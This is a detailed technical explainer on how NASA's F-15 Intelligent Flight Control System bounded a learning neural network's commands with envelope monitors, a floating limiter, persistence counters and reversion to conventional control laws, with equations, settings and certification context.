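# Bounding learned flight control with command limiters and reversion to conventional control laws

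## Why were neural networks put into flight controls, and why did they need a cap?

Learned flight control uses software that adjusts itself from data, usually a neural network, to help fly an aircraft. NASA tested it between 1999 and 2009 on a heavily modified F-15 fighter at its Dryden Flight Research Center in California, in a project called the Intelligent Flight Control System. In the later flights the network kept learning in the air, and nobody had a way to verify such a network as engineers verify ordinary flight software. The project therefore sent all the network's commands to the control surfaces through limiters and monitors in the conventional flight control computers, which could clip a command or disconnect the network and return the aircraft to its usual software. Engineers now call the general practice of using a trusted monitor to check an unproven function, and to replace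 it with a trusted one when something goes wrong, runtime assurance.

### Control laws, and what damage does to them

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electronics replace the cables and rods between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the stick and pedals, computers calculate how the surfaces should move, and actuators move them. The control laws are the equations the computers use. In the simplest form, the computers compare the pitch or roll rate the pilot has asked for with the rate the gyroscopes measure, and command a deflection proportional to the difference. The constant of proportionality is called the gain. A low gain makes the aircraft sluggish, and a high one makes it overshoot or oscillate.

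The control laws on NASA's F-15, an NF-15B with the tail number 837, also kept the aircraft stable. It had canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the aircraft was unstable with the canards held fixed. The computers, which had no mechanical backup, had to keep moving the canards in response to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

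One set of gains rarely suits a whole flight, because the same control-surface deflection has a much stronger effect on a fast aircraft than on a slow one. The usual solution is gain scheduling, which Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, describes as a partial form of adaptation. Engineers design a fixed controller, work out gains for a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations, and store them. In flight, the computer selects the set that matches the current airspeed, altitude and configuration. Because the controller is fixed at any one condition, engineers can check each set of gains by simulation and flight test at the condition for which they chose it. However, the aircraft can adapt only to conditions that the engineers listed beforehand.

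A control surface can jam at any angle and an airframe can lose any part, so Jacklin points out that a schedule covering all such cases would need infinitely many conditions. Even a simple failure can affect both pitch and roll. Bomben and colleagues simulated one in flight in which the left stabilator (one half of the all-moving tailplane) froze 4 degrees from its trim position. The right stabilator had to deflect a further 3 degrees to hold the nose where it was. Because the two halves of the tail now pushed unequally, the aircraft tended to roll, and each aileron had to move by more than 5.5 degrees to stop it. A pilot who pulls on the stick in that state gets some roll along with the pitch, which engineers call cross-coupling.

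Bomben and colleagues, two of them the project's own test pilots, say that a well-designed conventional control system tolerates a fairly large range of changes and performs worse as the changes become more extreme. In *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the fact sheet that introduced the project, NASA claims that a major failure leaves a predefined control system "virtually worthless", which seems too strong. Bomben and colleagues make a more modest, and therefore more persuasive, case for a learning controller. They say that pilots have landed some very severely damaged aircraft mostly through great skill and luck, and that an adaptive controller might reduce how much of both is required. It could do so only if the remaining control surfaces could still produce additional force.

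### Networks that stay fixed and networks that keep learning

The neural networks in this project were small. A network of this kind multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds the products, and some designs then apply a nonlinear function to the sum. Training changes the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

Safety depends on when the training stops. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, define a pre-trained network as one that learns the relation between inputs and outputs from examples with known answers, and does not change once in operation. An online-learning network adapts while it operates. For a tester, a pre-trained network is something like a lookup table, because the same inputs give the same output on every flight. The output of an online-learning network also depends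 on what has happened since it began to learn, so the same stick movement at the same speed and height may produce a different command ten minutes later. Mackall and colleagues dealt mainly with pre-trained networks and left the verification of online learning to NASA research then under way.

### The F-15 flights

The first network, which engineers had pre-trained on wind-tunnel data, flew in the spring of 1999. It held the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the forces and moments on the aircraft change with variables such as angle of attack or surface deflection. Tech Briefs reports that the network at first ran passively, receiving flight data and sending its outputs only to recording instruments. In a later stage, it supplied derivatives to an experimental controller, which used them to recompute its own gains in real time, and the pilot could switch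 quickly back to the conventional mode. Before the trial, Flight International reported that the network would run on a separate computer from the control laws.

The series took 15 flights in four weeks. Flight International quoted NASA as saying that the system worked extremely well overall, though it overshot somewhat in pitch and some pilots thought it "a bit sloppy". According to NASA's fact sheet, the network's contents stayed fixed throughout each flight, and the tests validated only the non-learning portions of the design. This contradicts the magazine's statement that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second. The magazine may have been referring to the recomputed gains.

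Generation I introduced learning in flight in 2003 by adding two algorithms to the pre-trained network. An identification algorithm estimated the derivatives from the aircraft's actual response, and an online-learning network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, stored the differences between those estimates and the wind-tunnel values. In principle, the controller could then use corrected derivatives. NASA had planned to insert simulated failures and show the system adapting to them, but its announcement at the end of the flights was narrower. NASA (2003) described the identification algorithm as passive and reported how well the two algorithms identified and retained the aircraft's characteristics, without mentioning the learning network steering the aircraft.

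Generation II did give a learning network a hand in the controls. It also dropped the attempt to find out what had changed. According to the project summary *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, the controller reduces the error between the desired and the actual response without regard to its cause, and for that reason engineers call the method direct adaptive control. (NASA's earlier documents use the label loosely, and apply it to Generation I as well.)

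The steps run as follows. A reference model calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond to the pilot's stick. A technique called dynamic inversion then runs simplified equations of motion backwards, from the acceleration wanted to the surface deflections that should produce it. Since the equations are simplified, and wrong once something has broken, an error remains. An ordinary feedback compensator with fixed gains works on that error, and the neural network adds a further correction, the neural augmentation command. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, write the correction as

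U_ad = WᵀB_a

where B_a is a set of quantities built from sensor readings, control commands and constant terms, and W holds the weights. The weights change throughout the flight, at a rate that depends on the error and on an adaptation gain chosen by the designers; a second term restrains their growth. The choice of adaptation gain is awkward. If it is too low, the network learns too slowly to help a pilot in trouble, while Jacklin notes that high values often produce rapid oscillations in the error, especially when the sensor signals are noisy.

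In 2006 this network learned in real time while the flight control software simulated failures by freezing the left stabilator or changing how the canards responded to angle of attack. Two pilots then flew formation and tracking tasks and gave mixed ratings. With the most severe canard failure, one pilot found that the network removed a tendency in formation flight to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's motion amplify each other. With the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off, the other pilot rated precise formation flying 4 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. With the network on, he still rated pitch 4, but rated the lateral axis 7. The network could thus make the aircraft harder to fly even when it worked as designed. *NASA #837 Tribute* (Rhoades, 2009) lists another first flight, with new neural networks, before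 the aircraft flew for the last time on 30 January 2009.

### Approval for research and approval for service

None of these flights amounted to civil certification. When Larson and colleagues describe the aircraft as "certified for flight test", they mean that NASA had cleared one research aircraft for chosen manoeuvres inside a restricted flight envelope, with a control room following each engagement of the network. Civil certification is a decision by an aviation authority, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that a design is fit for routine use in shared airspace. Jacklin observes that a military operator over restricted airspace might tolerate a rate of failure in an adaptive controller that a commercial operator could not.

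At the time, developers usually sought FAA approval for software by following DO-178B, a 1992 document from RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations. The FAA allowed other means of compliance but did not define any, so developers treated DO-178B as a requirement. Under DO-178B, developers first state what the software must do in testable terms. They derive the design and code from these requirements and trace each requirement to the code that meets it. They specify the tests, including the conditions and pass criteria, before they write any code, and they keep records so that others can check each step. The standard has no special provisions for software that learns.

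A controller that changes in flight fits this scheme badly because the scheme requires someone to say in advance what a correct result is. A network may have more than one correct set of weights, or none, and after some time in flight its weights are no longer the ones the testers examined. Some developers have argued that adaptive software can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B by existing methods. Jacklin agrees that they could produce the documents, but objects that the standard provides no measure of whether the documents are good enough. He adds that the FAA and its representatives would have little basis for judging, because there is no approved adaptive controller to compare against.

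Jacklin reported in 2008 that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace, except for gain scheduling. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that this was still true in June 2024. They add that guidance from EASA, the European authority, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not more autonomous systems such as theirs. Their own online-learning controller had by then flown on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. The jet and its experimental fly-by-wire system had European certification, but the learning controller flew only as an experiment. Engineers have flown learning controllers in research for two decades, but none was known to have entered certified civil service by mid-2024.

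### The command that could break the aircraft

Jacklin also states the basic objection to a learning controller, which is that its freedom to make fast, automatic adjustments might save a damaged aircraft but could make a healthy one unflyable if the controller malfunctioned. The F-15's hardware added to this concern. Its flight control system had four redundant channels, but the neural network ran on a single-string computer, which had no redundant copy to expose a fault. A bad weight, a programming error or a failed component could have corrupted the network's output.

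Larson and colleagues treated a hardover, an erroneous command that quickly drives a control surface to an extreme and holds it there, as their worst case. At high speed, this can load the structure beyond its strength and subject the pilot to violent accelerations. The pilots also required that switching the network off not change the acceleration by more than 0.5 g sideways or 2 g vertically from trimmed flight.

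Switching from the network-assisted controller back to the conventional control laws, called reversion, came too late to protect the aircraft by itself. In one simulated pitch hardover, a monitor cut the network off when the aircraft reached 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A pilot reaching for a switch could hardly have done better. So the engineers also capped the command to keep a hardover from building up dangerous loads before reversion. The cap could not simply be small, because an aircraft with a jammed stabilator needs large and lasting corrections. Bomben and colleagues required limits that would allow those corrections but stop a hardover, even though the two might look much the same at first.

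## How did the network's commands reach the control surfaces, and what could cut them off?

The network sent three numbers, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, to a fixed controller in the flight control computers. The controller combined them with its own calculations and worked out how far each control surface should move. However strangely the network behaved internally, it could affect the aircraft only through those three numbers, so they gave NASA a convenient place to put a limit.

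### From the stick to the surfaces

In the flights of 2006, a pull on the stick went first to the reference model. For pitch, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give it as

q_ref / δ_lon = K_lon ω² (s + L_α) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

where q_ref is the desired pitch rate and δ_lon is the fore-and-aft position of the stick. The gain K_lon sets how much response the pilot gets for each inch of stick movement. The natural frequency ω and the damping ζ describe the short-period mode, a quick nodding motion in pitch: ω sets how fast the nodding is, and ζ how soon it dies away. L_α depends on how steeply lift rises with angle of attack, and s is the Laplace variable, which stands for differentiation with respect to time. The roll model is simpler:

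p_ref / δ_lat = K_lat / (τ_r s + 1)

When the pilot moves the stick sideways by δ_lat and holds it there, the desired roll rate p_ref climbs smoothly towards K_lat δ_lat and covers about 63% of the distance in τ_r seconds.

The reference models also supply the desired angular acceleration, which is the starting point for dynamic inversion. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) describe the calculation, as they simulated it for NASA at West Virginia University, in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*. The computer estimates the acceleration produced by the aircraft's present motion, subtracts it from the desired acceleration, and divides the remainder by the effectiveness of the control surfaces. With three axes and several surfaces, the effectiveness is a matrix, B, and the computer multiplies by its inverse instead of dividing.

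A frozen stabilator makes B wrong. The inversion still counts on both halves of the tail, so a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching moment. The aircraft no longer follows the reference model, and the feedback compensator responds with

U_dd = K_p x_e + K_i ∫x_e dt + K_d ẋ_e

Here x_e is the error between the desired and measured rates, and ẋ_e is its rate of change. K_p, K_i and K_d are fixed gains on x_e, the accumulated error and ẋ_e, respectively. The result, U_dd, is an angular acceleration, which the computer combines with the reference model's command before the inversion. The neural augmentation command enters at the same point and in the same units, degrees per second squared.

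Bomben and colleagues report that the first design used dynamic inversion in all three axes, including yaw. To produce a clean roll, this kind of controller calculates in advance how much yaw to add. With one stabilator frozen, the calculated amount was wrong and added to the cross-coupling, which the network did not reduce. The team therefore gave the yaw axis a classical controller based on the rate of change of sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel as seen from above.

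### What the network added

As before, the neural augmentation command for each axis is U_ad = WᵀB_a, the sum of the inputs in B_a, each times its weight in W. Larson and colleagues give two more equations for how the weights change:

Ẇ = −G(Z B_a + L|Z|W)

Z = K_zp x_e + K_zi ∫x_e dt + K_zd ẋ_e

Ẇ is the rate at which the weights change. Z is the learning signal, which is computed from the same error as the compensator's output but with its own gains, K_zp, K_zi and K_zd. G is the adaptation gain, L sets how strongly the rule restrains the weights, and |Z| is the magnitude of Z.

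The first term in the bracket changes a weight when its input and the error occur together. One input is constant, so if the nose stays too low after a stabilator jams, that input's weight changes for as long as the error lasts, and the network builds up a steady correction. If an error in roll appears whenever the pilot asks for pitch, the weight on the pitch command changes instead, and the network learns to apply some roll control with each pull on the stick. The second term pulls the weights back towards zero, whatever the sign of the error. When the error is zero, both terms vanish and the weights stop changing. The computer repeated the update 80 times a second.

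In the general design, B_a also contains products of inputs from different groups, which let the network represent more complicated relations. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that neither version flown with a learning network in control used these products, because the team wanted to limit the number of weights. The 2006 networks had six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw, with one weight per input, for a total of 23 weights. An engineer could have computed the output at any instant by hand, but the network was still hard to verify because its weights kept changing.

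This simplicity reduced performance. Napolitano and colleagues compared a sigma-pi network, from this family, with two more elaborate networks in simulation. All three generally improved the response after a failure, but only the two more elaborate ones could handle the right stabilator being locked at +8 degrees.

The choice of inputs caused more trouble in flight. The 2006 networks used the compensator's output, U_dd, as part of an input, which Burken and colleagues call perhaps their most harmful feature. U_dd and Z come from the same error and usually have the same sign, so their product rarely changes sign and the weight tends to grow in one direction. A larger weight on U_dd has the same effect as a higher compensator gain. The network's commands also arrived four or five update steps late, or roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds, which produced errors that learning could not remove. The weight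 kept growing, the aircraft began to oscillate, and the oscillation produced new errors for the network to learn from. The improved version, Generation IIa, removed U_dd from the inputs.

The designers had put some restraints inside the network itself. A dead zone stopped a weight from changing while the error was small, and fixed limits kept each weight within a range. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes say that the team set the dead zones at 120% of the errors observed during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator. Larson and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded, but the bounds may be large, and a proof about the equations does not protect against a failed processor. The dead zones and weight limits were settings in the research computer's own configuration files, so a fault that corrupted a command might have corrupted them too.

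### One research computer and four redundant channels

Each of the four channels in the flight control system had three processors. According to Bomben and colleagues, two of them handled ordinary work, including running the conventional control laws and managing redundancy. The third ran the research control laws, which were the fixed controller that the network assisted. Although these laws were experimental, they had the protection of four channels.

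The network ran outside this system, on the Airborne Research Test System, a computer with three processor boards. Two boards ran research software and the third communicated with the aircraft. The boards did not back one another up, so the path from the network to the flight controls was single-string.

Larson and colleagues say the team chose this arrangement early because it simplified the hardware and software. In the conference version of their paper, they add that it kept costs down. Engineers could load a new experiment into the research computer without rebuilding its basic software, and change gains and limits through a configuration file without recompiling. They checked each new network by running the same test case in the original design software, then as generated code on a workstation, and finally on the research computer with simulated aircraft data buses. The last result never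 matched the first exactly, because the bus carried 64-bit numbers in 16-bit form, so they accepted a small difference.

Using a single research computer meant losing redundancy. Four channels protect an aircraft because the computers can compare their outputs and reject one that disagrees. A wrong command from the research computer could reach all four channels alike, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Copies of the research computer would have exposed a failed component but not a mistake in the learning rule, because every copy would have made the same mistake. The team would therefore have needed an independent limit on the command anyway, which makes the single computer easier to defend than it first appears.

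The limits and monitors ran in the redundant flight control computers. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes place them in the processor for the flight-critical control laws. Each neural augmentation command passed through the floating limiter, a moving window that clips commands persisting in one direction. The envelope monitor separately checked how the aircraft was flying.

### Fixed ranges for the aircraft's motion

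The envelope monitor, called Pick-a-Limit, compared measured flight quantities with fixed ranges and triggered reversion if any one of them left its range. The pilot could choose between two sets of ranges. These are some of the limits that Larson and colleagues list:

| Quantity | Narrower envelope | Wider envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | −5° to 5° | −5° to 5° |
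| Bank angle | −90° to 90° | −180° to 180° |
| Pitch rate | −45 to 45°/s | −60 to 60°/s |
| Roll rate | −75 to 75°/s | −300 to 300°/s |
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | −0.5 to 0.5 g | −1 to 1 g |
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

A full roll would exceed the narrower limit on bank angle, but the wider one allows any bank angle. The simulated hardover described earlier triggered the monitor at 6 g rather than at the 5 g limit. The figures would agree if the limit excludes the 1 g of level flight.

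The monitor also checked dynamic pressure, the pressure from the aircraft's motion through the air, which determines how hard the air pushes on a deflected surface. The upper limit was 733 pounds per square foot for most tests and 550 for the most severe simulated failures. Other checks covered the positions of the stick, pedals and throttle, and most settings required the flaps to be up and the wheels off the ground.

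All these quantities indicate danger to the structure only indirectly, and the team had hoped to monitor the structural loads themselves. Bomben and colleagues say they tried to run an onboard model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places in the airframe, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They later thought the model was too inaccurate for this use anyway. Engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing its predictions with flight measurements, and each adjustment on board would have meant changing and retesting flight software. They instead used the model to predict loads before flights and to monitor them from the control room.

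### Setting up a test and leaving it

Pilots set up each test through three menus on an ordinary cockpit display. They selected the envelope in Pick-a-Limit and the network in Choose-a-Test. In Dial-a-Gain, they selected a simulated failure, such as a stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim, or a small test signal to the surfaces. The later software offered three networks, two of them with a choice of four sources for the sideslip angle, because the engineers were unsure how good that signal was.

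The menus allowed about 450 test configurations, of which the team flew only a small subset. Fully engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button actions. The control room cleared each selection beforehand, the pilot or flight test engineer confirmed it aloud, and the control room then checked it against the instruments. Bomben and colleagues say the sequence felt intuitive after enough simulator practice. The checks also gave protection that no limiter could, since even a healthy network can be dangerous if the crew engages it with the wrong failure selected.

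The pilot could disengage the system in three ways, and the monitors could disengage it automatically. In either case, the aircraft returned to the conventional control laws. This also took the fixed research controller out of use, although it ran on redundant processors and could fly the aircraft with the network off. After a breach of the envelope, the flight control computers sent a flag to the control room, where the display marked the quantity that had exceeded its limit in red until the pilot cycled the mode switch.

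Reversion returned the pilot to an intact aircraft because the stabilator failure was only simulated in software, whereas real damage would have remained. Bomben and colleagues ruled out simulated stabilator failures larger than 4 degrees because suddenly returning to the normal aircraft, perhaps after a detected fault or an encounter with another aircraft's wake, would have jolted it too much.

### The monitor scheme from West Virginia University

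Before the flights, Napolitano and colleagues designed a more elaborate monitor and tested it in simulation. It divided a test into three operating modes. In nominal mode, the conventional control laws flew the aircraft. In research mode, the network-assisted controller flew it with no failure present, and in simulated failure mode, the same controller flew it with a control surface disabled in software. The pilot could not go straight from nominal mode to simulated failure mode, so the network-assisted controller always had to fly the healthy aircraft first.

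The monitor grouped abnormal situations into nine categories:

| Category | Abnormal situation | Flags besides green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure in the flight controls, propulsion, electrical or other aircraft systems | Red |
| 2 | Failure reported by the research computer | Red |
| 3 | Mach number or altitude outside the permitted range | Red |
| 4 | Excessive acceleration, angular rate, angle of attack or sideslip | Red |
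| 5 | Unsuitable configuration, such as low fuel or a misplaced centre of gravity | Red |
| 6 | Failure of the data bus | Red |
| 7 | Aircraft not following the commanded angular rates | Yellow or red |
| 8 | Excessive movement of the control surfaces | Yellow or red |
| 9 | Excessive activity in the neural network | Yellow or red |

The last three categories are matters of degree, so the designers gave each signal an inner and an outer pair of bounds, which moved with the signal's recent behaviour. Crossing the inner bounds often enough within a short time raised a yellow flag, and crossing the outer ones raised a red flag. In research mode, a yellow flag let the pilot continue but not introduce a failure. In simulated failure mode, a yellow flag removed the failure and left the network-assisted controller engaged. A red flag in either mode returned the aircraft to the conventional control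 laws. The pilot could enter research mode only if the first seven categories were green. At that stage, the seventh measured how well the conventional control laws were following commands.

One simulated flight went through most of these steps. The pilot engaged research mode at 15, 30 and 50 seconds, and each time the surfaces moved too much and the monitor switched back to nominal mode. The aircraft was in research mode again at 60 seconds, and at 70 seconds the right stabilator locked at −4 degrees. Five seconds later the surface movements crossed the inner bounds, and the monitor removed the failure but kept research mode. Shortly afterwards they crossed the outer bounds, and the monitor restored the conventional control laws. The designers chose demanding stick inputs to trip the bounds, so the run is good evidence that the logic worked, but not of how often ordinary flying would cause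 nuisance reversions.

NASA flew a simpler system. When *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* appeared, after a design review in September 2004, the controller design was complete but the monitor software was not. Larson and colleagues cite the West Virginia group's work for the floating limiter, but the safety monitors they describe have no yellow flag that removes a simulated failure and leaves the network engaged.

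### From 36 signals to six

Much of the simplification had happened during the West Virginia study. Napolitano and colleagues began with 36 candidate signals. Half described how well the aircraft tracked the commanded angular rates. For each axis, they included the error, its mean, its standard deviation, and the rate of change of each. The other half described the network. For each axis, they included its output, the sum of its weights, the sum of its weight updates, and the rate of change of each.

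Extensive simulation showed that any of the 36 could be the first to detect an abnormal situation, so none was redundant. The report illustrates this with two simulated control surface failures. In the first, the network's output crossed its bounds and raised a red flag while the sum of the weights stayed within its own bounds. In the second, the reverse happened.

The group nevertheless kept only six signals, the tracking error and the network output in each of the three axes. It chose this after discussions with NASA's technical representative, to make the scheme simpler and easier to validate. Napolitano and colleagues argue that abnormal situations will show up in these six. They say that additional signals can give earlier warning, but that tighter bounds on the six can do the same, with more false alarms.

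That argument does not fully cover the second failure, in which the output stayed within its bounds throughout. A better argument is that, by the equation for U_ad, the weights affect the aircraft only through the output, so they do no harm while the output is acceptable. Large weights can still be a sign of later harm, because two of them may cancel each other until a manoeuvre changes one of the inputs, and then the output can jump. The sum of the weights does not reliably reveal this, since a large positive weight and a large negative one also cancel in the sum.

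In a NASA simulator run of Generation IIa with no failure present, Larson and colleagues recorded four yaw weights that grew throughout the test. The weights stayed well below one, and disengaging the network disturbed yaw only slightly. In flight, engineers in the control room could follow the weights for each axis on strip charts, so they could watch at least some of what the six-signal monitor left out.

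## How does the floating limiter bound a neural network's commands?

The floating limiter's window followed the neural augmentation command only slowly. Quick changes inside the window passed through unaltered, but the limiter clipped a command that kept moving in one direction once it reached the edge. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the flight control computers reverted to the conventional control laws.

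### Why a fixed cap was unsatisfactory

According to Larson and colleagues, the limiter had to stop a hardover and still allow the network full surface authority at the actuators' maximum rates. A fixed cap cannot do both. Suppose an aircraft with a frozen stabilator needs a steady pitch correction of 150 deg/s². The cap must then be at least 150 deg/s² in each direction, so a fault could swing the command from +150 to −150 in one step, a change of 300. NASA's pitch window extended 52 deg/s² to either side of the command. The window could move over time to allow the full 150 deg/s² correction, but it would limit a sudden change to about 52 deg/s².

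Capping the command's rate of change tightly enough to stop a hardover would also slow the small, rapid corrections that keep an aircraft steady, and delay in a control loop tends to cause oscillation. The floating limiter instead limits how fast the window can move, so small corrections within it can be as fast as the actuators allow.

The limiter grew out of the West Virginia monitor scheme, which Perhinschi, Napolitano and colleagues described in *Design of safety monitor schemes for a fault tolerant flight control system* (2006). Napolitano and colleagues had set out two versions of the limiter in their report of 2004. The first calculated its bounds from the signal's own statistics:

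upper bound = x̄ + bσ + bias

lower bound = x̄ − bσ − bias

Here x̄ is the signal's recent average, σ is its standard deviation, and b and the bias are constants. Inserting a simulated failure disturbs every signal at once, so the designers used larger constants for a set time afterwards to stop the monitor from cancelling the failure immediately. A drawback of statistical bounds is that oscillation increases σ, so a network that began to oscillate would have widened its own limits. The second, simplified version replaced the statistics with a window width and a speed chosen in advance, and NASA's limiter followed this version.

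### The update rules

At each time step n, the simplified limiter calculates a new upper bound UB and a new lower bound LB from the signal s:

UB(n) = min{ s(n) + Δ, UB(n−1) + R[t(n) − t(n−1)] }

LB(n) = max{ s(n) − Δ, LB(n−1) − R[t(n) − t(n−1)] }

The half-width Δ is the distance from the middle of the window to either edge. The drift rate R is the fastest speed at which a bound can move outwards, and t is time. The upper bound stays Δ above the signal as long as the signal rises no faster than R. If the signal rises faster, the gap between them shrinks.

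In the second formula, Napolitano and colleagues print UB(n−1) instead of the LB(n−1) shown above, which is almost certainly a misprint. With their version, the lower bound would lie just below the previous upper bound. At 80 updates a second and a drift rate of 1 deg/s³, the window could never be more than 0.025 deg/s² wide, and the limiter would clip almost every movement. This contradicts their description, in which the signal may vary at any rate within a range set by Δ.

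Even with this correction, the formulas work only if s is the command after clipping. If s were the raw command, a jump from 0 to 300 with a half-width of 52 would immediately raise the lower bound to 248, above the upper bound, which would still be near 52.

The formulas also differ slightly from the descriptions in words. Larson and colleagues describe a window that drifts as a whole towards a position centred on the command. In the formulas, the bounds move slowly only when they move outward, and the bound behind the command follows it immediately. Suppose the command starts at 0 in a window from −52 to 52 deg/s² and rises quickly to 40. The lower bound rises to −12, so the command can then fall quickly only that far. A rapid oscillation could therefore span 52 deg/s² under the formulas, but 104 deg/s² in a window that moved as a whole. It is unclear from the published descriptions which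 rule the flight software used. Both rules give the same result for a command that starts in the middle of the window and moves in only one direction.

The units in Larson and colleagues' settings show that the window applied to the command, and the drift rate to changes in it. The window's width is in degrees per second squared, the unit of the command, and its drift is in degrees per second cubed. Larson and colleagues also write that the window centres on the "command rate", which could wrongly suggest that it limited how fast the command changed.

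### What happened at the edge

When the command reached a bound, the limiter replaced it with the value of the bound from the first time step, without allowing time for the command to turn back. Because the bound kept drifting outwards, the clipped command could still move in the same direction at the drift rate. Larson and colleagues therefore call this rate limiting, while Napolitano and colleagues call it clamping.

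The flight control computers also signalled the network to stop learning. Clipping leaves part of the error uncorrected, and under the learning rule the weights would keep changing in response to it. The network could then build up a correction far larger than the aircraft needed and apply it once there was room in the window. Unlike clipping and reversion, the stop signal depended on the research computer to act on it, and a faulty one might not have done so.

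A persistence counter starts when the limiter begins clipping the network's command. It counts consecutive time steps at the bound and resets to zero if the signal turns back before the count reaches its limit. If the count reaches the limit, the aircraft reverts to the conventional control laws. Napolitano and colleagues included the counter to avoid many nuisance reversions, since a healthy network might touch a bound briefly.

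A 20-second simulation demonstrated the sequence, with settings chosen only to show it working. The right stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim at 7 seconds and came free at 15 seconds. The network's roll command crossed its upper bound at 15.275 seconds. The limiter clipped it immediately, and the counter raised the flag for reversion 0.125 seconds later. The crossing came after the failure had ended, presumably because the network was still correcting for it.

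Resetting the counter can prevent the limiter from stopping an oscillation. Larson and colleagues argue that commands can move freely inside the window because they do not persist in one direction long enough to cause trouble. That is reasonable for a hardover but less so for an oscillation, which was a known problem with the 2006 networks. NASA set the roll counter to 0.25 seconds. If it reset as the West Virginia design did, a roll command that oscillated more than twice a second would never have stayed at one edge long enough to cause reversion. The limiter would have bounded the size of the oscillation, but the pilot, the control room or the envelope monitor would have had to end it.

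The last part of the limiter was a fixed outer range. A command that grows slowly enough never reaches the edge of the floating window, because the window moves with it, so Napolitano and colleagues stopped the window's bounds from moving beyond constant values. In NASA's version, a command that exceeded the fixed range disengaged the network.

### A sudden jump and a slow climb

Larson and colleagues give these settings for roll and pitch:

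| Setting | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the window | 200 deg/s² | 52 deg/s² |
| Drift rate before a failure | 1 deg/s³ | 1 deg/s³ |
| Persistence time | 0.25 s | 0.10 s |
| Outer range | ±775 deg/s² | ±300 deg/s² |

The corresponding yaw settings were a half-width of 0.10, a drift rate of 0.01, a persistence time of 0.25 seconds and a range of 0.2. Larson and colleagues list them in the same units, but the values are hundreds or thousands of times smaller. The yaw network evidently had very little authority, unless its command used a different scale.

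In the pitch axis, for example, the command might be zero before a failure, with the window running from −52 to 52. A fault then makes the command jump to 300, the limit of the outer range. The limiter passes on 52 and the persistence counter starts. Over the next 0.10 seconds, or eight updates at the network's rate, the upper bound rises by only 0.1. The fixed controller therefore receives a command between 52 and 52.1 before the aircraft reverts to the conventional control laws.

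The command is an angular acceleration, so multiplying it by the time gives the pitch rate the fault can add. If the aircraft responded perfectly, 52 deg/s² for 0.10 seconds would add 5.2 degrees per second, and 300 deg/s² would add 30. Napolitano and colleagues say the project planned most of its research manoeuvres for Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet. At that speed, an aircraft whose flight path curves upwards at 5.2 degrees per second pulls about 2.2 g more than in level flight. The true disturbance should be smaller, because the conventional control laws would begin to slow the rotation before the flight path fully followed the nose. Still, this rough estimate is close to the 2 g that the pilots allowed for a disengagement, which suggests that a much wider window or a much longer wait would have exceeded their limit.

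A jump to 50, however, fits inside the window, so the limiter passes it on in full and the persistence counter never starts. If the fault holds the command at 50, the window slowly recentres on it and the limiter still takes no action. The half-width is therefore also the largest sudden error that the limiter will pass indefinitely. NASA relied on the compensator and the envelope monitor to protect against such errors.

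For a command that grows steadily from zero at a rate r, the time until it meets the edge is

Δ / (r − R)

as long as r is greater than R. With the same pitch settings, a command growing at 10 deg/s³ meets the bound after 5.8 seconds, when both have reached about 58 deg/s². If r is equal to R or smaller, the command never meets the bound.

The outer range stops a command that grows slowly enough for the window to keep up with it. With a drift setting of 50 deg/s³, a command that grows at 50 deg/s³ stays in the middle of the window and reaches 300 deg/s² after 6 seconds, when only the outer range stops it. NASA used a pitch setting of 50 deg/s³ for only the first 3 seconds after freezing the stabilator at trim. The setting then rose to 90 deg/s³, so the same command would still have avoided the window's edge and reached 300 deg/s² after 6 seconds. With the setting of 1 deg/s³ used before a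 failure, an undetected climb to 300 deg/s² would have taken five minutes.

### Three drift settings for one test

Larson and colleagues found it hard to choose one group of settings for a whole test. On a healthy aircraft the network has little to correct, so its command is very small and a tight limit does not interfere with it. When a stabilator freezes, the limiter must let the network build up a correction quickly and then maintain and adjust it. The team therefore used one drift setting before the failure, another for a 3-second transition after the flight control computers inserted the failure, and a third for the rest of the test. According to their table of settings, the half-width, persistence time and outer range stayed the same throughout.

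With a pitch drift of 1 deg/s³, the window needed 52 seconds to move by its own half-width. Before a failure, the floating limiter was therefore close to the fixed cap that NASA had found unsatisfactory. It began to float in earnest only when a failure gave the network a reason to send large commands. These were the drift rates after a failure, in deg/s³:

| Simulated failure | Roll, first 3 s | Roll, afterwards | Pitch, first 3 s | Pitch, afterwards |
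|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilator frozen at trim | 150 | 500 | 50 | 90 |
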